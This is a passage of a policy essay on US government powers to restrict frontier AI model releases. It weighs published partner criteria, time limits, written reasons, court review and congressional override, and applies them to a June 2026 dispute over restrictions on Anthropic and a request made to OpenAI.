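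No American official is known to have demanded particular content before a release, though Trump has signed an order against "woke AI". China's political requirements are public, which makes it an awkward example for supporters of disclosure. Publication helps only if companies can refuse or sue. An American developer would have a much better chance of doing so than a Chinese one, because the First Amendment restricts what the government can demand.

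The evidence on mistakes is better. Officials restricted Fable 5 over a technique that turned up flaws weaker models could also find, and Michael dropped his claim about Claude after Anthropic could answer it. In both cases the company knew facts that officials had missed or ignored. But telling the company alone might have been enough, so these cases mainly support giving reasons to the people a decision affects.

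#### Publishing the rules but not the test

In Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, officials would publish the criteria for trusted partners but keep the benchmark classified. They could also publish the review procedure. Examination boards similarly publish a syllabus and keep the questions secret.

This would address most of the reasons for secrecy. A hostile government could try to set up a company that met the published criteria, but officials could still check applicants' ownership and security. Developers would know how long the review could last and whom to ask, without learning how to fail the test on purpose.

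Publishing the rules would only partly satisfy the argument for disclosure. A bank that officials had rejected could compare itself with the criteria, and favouritism would be easier to prove if officials also published the list of partners. A developer could point out that a political demand wasn't in the published procedure, although an official could still make the demand by phone. Publication wouldn't help anyone catch a mistake in the test itself, so the government would still need outside assessors like those Liu proposes. Even so, it would reduce security very little and remove much of the uncertainty.

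### Limits on the power to restrict a model

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to make that power temporary, require disclosure and court review, and possibly give itself a way to reverse the president's decision.

The table applies these ideas, along with published partner criteria, to June 2026. The time limits are only examples.

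| Proposal | Effect on the directive to Anthropic | Effect on the request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions expire after 14 days | The controls end on 26 June instead of 30 June | None, since the preview lasted 13 days |
| Written reasons within two days | Anthropic can answer the government's concerns much sooner | Officials explain their concerns, if the law covers requests |
| Court hearing within a week | A judge hears the case by 19 June | None, unless a request counts as a decision |
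| Override by Congress | Probably none in 18 days | Probably none in 13 days |
| Published partner criteria | The controls still happen, but outsiders can see why some organisations got Mythos 5 back first | Outsiders can judge the choice of about 20 early customers |

A time limit stops an emergency measure from becoming permanent by default, but its length matters. A 30-day limit would have changed nothing in June. A very short one could force officials to let a model back before its developer had fixed a serious problem. Congress could allow extensions but require officials to produce new evidence for each one.

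Written reasons would probably have made the most difference to Anthropic. The company could have immediately run its comparison with weaker models and shown the results to officials, other experts or a judge. Some reasons would have to remain classified, but in this case the concern came from another company's research on a public product.

Quick court review would help only if judges had a clear test to apply. Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit considered the same dispute within a month of each other and reached opposite results, partly because they applied different statutes, only one of which mentions an "adversary". If Congress let the commerce secretary restrict any model that "may threaten national security", judges would probably defer to almost any decision. They could review decisions more closely if the law required evidence that a model gave attackers substantially more help than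 models already on sale. On Anthropic's evidence, the case against Fable 5 would have failed that test.

It is hard for Congress to override an executive decision. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel one merely by voting against it. Congress has to pass a measure and send it to the president, who can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. When Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency declaration on the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Congress could get around this by making any restriction expire after, say, 60 days unless Congress voted to continue it. The president would then need a majority in Congress to keep the restriction in place.

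Loesel would object to creating a power over releases because the next administration would inherit it. He thinks voluntary tests at CAISI are enough. That was reasonable when he wrote in May, but the administration restricted Fable 5 the following month without any new statute, so refusing to write one doesn't keep the president out of release decisions. Still, a new law risks merely adding to the president's existing powers. The Center for American Progress tries to prevent this by applying its limits to every restriction, whichever legal authority officials use.

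Officials could still ask developers to delay or limit a release, since a request needs no legal authority. Congress could require them to record each such request, tell the relevant committees within a few days and publish it once the model is out. Officials talk to developers constantly and might become less willing to raise concerns if every conversation created paperwork, so the duty would have to cover only requests that held up a launch, as the one to OpenAI did.
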